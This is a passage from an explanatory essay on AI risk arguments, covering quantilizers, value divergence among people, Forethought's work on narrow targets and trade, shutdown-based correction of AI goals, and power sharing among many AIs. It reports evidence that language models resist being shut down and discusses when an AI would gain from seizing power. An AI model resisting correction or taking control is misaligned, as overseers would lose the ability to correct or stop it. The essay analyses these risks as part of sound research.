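One gentler design is the quantilizer. It takes plans from a familiar source, such as plans people might come up with, and chooses at random among the best-scoring 1%. If one plan in a million from that source is a disaster with a high score, a maximizer may well choose it, while the chance that a quantilizer does is at most 1 in 10,000. The quantilizer also gives up much of the benefit of a harder search, so a developer competing with others might not want it.

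### The same argument among humans

Carlsmith points out that the argument from hard optimization should apply to any two agents whose values differ slightly, including two people. Some of his friends would be content with a future that repeats one blissful experience forever, which Yudkowsky regards as a loss of nearly all value. If they still felt that way after careful reflection, they would be much like a paperclip maximizer by Yudkowsky's values.

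Even two utilitarians who both want to fill the universe with pleasure, but disagree slightly about which pleasure is best, could each see the other's universe as full of the wrong stuff. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then end on opposite sides of it. Taken far enough, the argument also counts against a person's own future self, whose values will have changed a little after reading a book or falling in love.

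Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion, and thinks many people would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But anyone who rejects it has to explain what protects humans from each other. People might come to agree after enough reflection, though nobody has shown that they would. Their selfish wants might be satisfied quickly, leaving room for generous ones, but the same might be true of an AI.

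Most people would probably find a stranger's ideal future odd, and lacking in some things they love, but not empty. This weakens the idea that any difference in values would make the future empty. It doesn't refute the pessimists, because an AI's values could differ from human values far more than two people's values do.

### A narrow target and an empty future

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies a similar worry to all of humanity in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). The essay starts from the group's earlier conclusion that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value. But a narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but engineers build aeroplanes because they aim to, and wings evolved more than once without anyone aiming for them.

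According to the essay, people are unlikely to aim well enough. They now agree that health and wealth are good, but these are useful for almost any purpose. Once technology can provide exactly what each moral view wants, a life designed for maximum pleasure may look nothing like one designed to satisfy preferences. The essay compares people today to walkers who have each gone ten metres from the same spot in slightly different directions. They are still close together, but after a hundred miles they will be far apart.

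Greater wealth might make people more generous, because they would run out of things to want for themselves. Like Dai, Forethought expects most resources to go to whichever wants are satisfied most slowly, but those wants could be selfish or silly, such as a wish for ever more shrines to oneself. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, which is about 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would earn at a 5% return.

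William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the essay's authors, once estimated that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5–10%.

Forethought measures futures against the best one possible, so a future with even 1% of that value might be wonderful. A commenter in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value as barren. Our own world with all its suffering removed might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value of a great future, and few people would call it hollow.

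In the third premise, "almost nothing of worth" can mean almost nothing compared with the best future, or almost nothing at all. A slightly wrong goal could easily waste 99.999% of the possible value and still leave a world that people would love to live in. The universe ends up empty only if the AI's goal leaves out something that everything else people value depends on, or includes none of the things people value.

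If knowledge and remarkable machines are good in themselves, almost any ambitious agent will make the future somewhat better as a by-product of pursuing its goal. Forethought doubts that this would come close to the best possible future. An agent that values these things only as means will tend to produce far less of them than one that values them for their own sake, just as someone who buys books to become well read will own far fewer than someone who wants to own as many as possible.

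### Correcting the AI in time

The fourth premise is that nothing else can limit the AI. Grace thought this needed much more evidence. Many agents, including companies and political parties, already have aims that don't match everyone else's, and laws and social pressure keep them more or less in check. If AI gains influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people correct its mistakes faster than its influence grows.

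Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show how correction could work in their model. At regular intervals, a person sees the state of the world and can change the AI's goal or switch the AI off. If the AI might behave in the worst possible way, the person should switch it off immediately. If it doesn't waste resources, the person can put whatever currently matters most into its goal and update the goal as the world changes. Each step then makes things better, as long as the AI works slowly enough for the person to react. If the AI can also leave everything outside its current goal untouched, the process eventually reaches the best possible state.

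Neth objects that this requires people to measure everything they care about, and if they could, they would hardly have given the AI an incomplete goal. Neth prefers the cruder rule of letting the AI optimize until things seem to be getting worse and then stopping it. This requires only a general sense of whether life is improving, but it also requires an AI that lets people stop it. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist being shut down, though some of this may be role-play.

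Many writers expect a capable AI to resist correction because power helps with almost any goal, but critics dispute that this is enough to make it try to take over. Its incentive also depends on how much of what it values it could get without taking control. A paperclip maximizer would get almost nothing from a future that humans control, so it has a lot to gain from seizing power. An AI that would be satisfied with a single galaxy might do nearly as well by living peacefully with humans, especially if it would lose that galaxy after a failed takeover.

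### If many agents share power

Many AIs and people with different goals may share control of the future. If each AI fills its own region with a different trivial object, such as paperclips or staples, people gain nothing from the variety. But sharing power makes it more likely that at least one agent cares about something people value.

Suppose each AI independently has a 1% chance of sharing people's values. If one AI controls everything, people have a 1% chance of a good universe. If 100 AIs split the universe equally, there is a 63% chance that at least one shares people's values, though that AI would probably control only about 1% of the resources. The expected share is 1% in both cases, so spreading the risk doesn't help someone who considers twice the resources twice as good, but it greatly helps someone who would be nearly satisfied with a few galaxies. The advantage shrinks if the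 AIs make similar mistakes, which is likely if developers train them on similar data.

Agents can also trade. Forethought gives the example of a majority that wants a pleasant, recognisably human life in the Milky Way and a minority that wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could keep the Milky Way while the minority took every other galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups might also share the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and the other mainly about wisdom, they could create beings that are very blissful and very wise.

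Trade works less well when each group wants as much as possible of one particular thing. If a paperclip maximizer and a staple maximizer divide the universe, neither has much to offer the other. Even similar views can be hard to reconcile. Two groups devoted to worshipping different gods may have less to trade with each other than either has with a group that cares mostly about the environment.

Sharing power has its own dangers. A group that doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them unless a group that does care hands over resources. Whether the second group gives in or refuses, it is worse off than if the first had never existed. Forethought thinks that even a small share of resources spent carrying out such threats could cancel most of the good in the future, at least on views that give bad things more weight than good ones. Competition could also leave nobody in control,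 so that whatever spreads fastest would come to dominate.

Concentrated power avoids some of these problems, but it removes the benefits of trade if the few who hold power all care about the wrong things. Shared power therefore looks considerably safer for people who mainly want modest things, provided the agents who share it can prevent threats and at least one of them cares about people.
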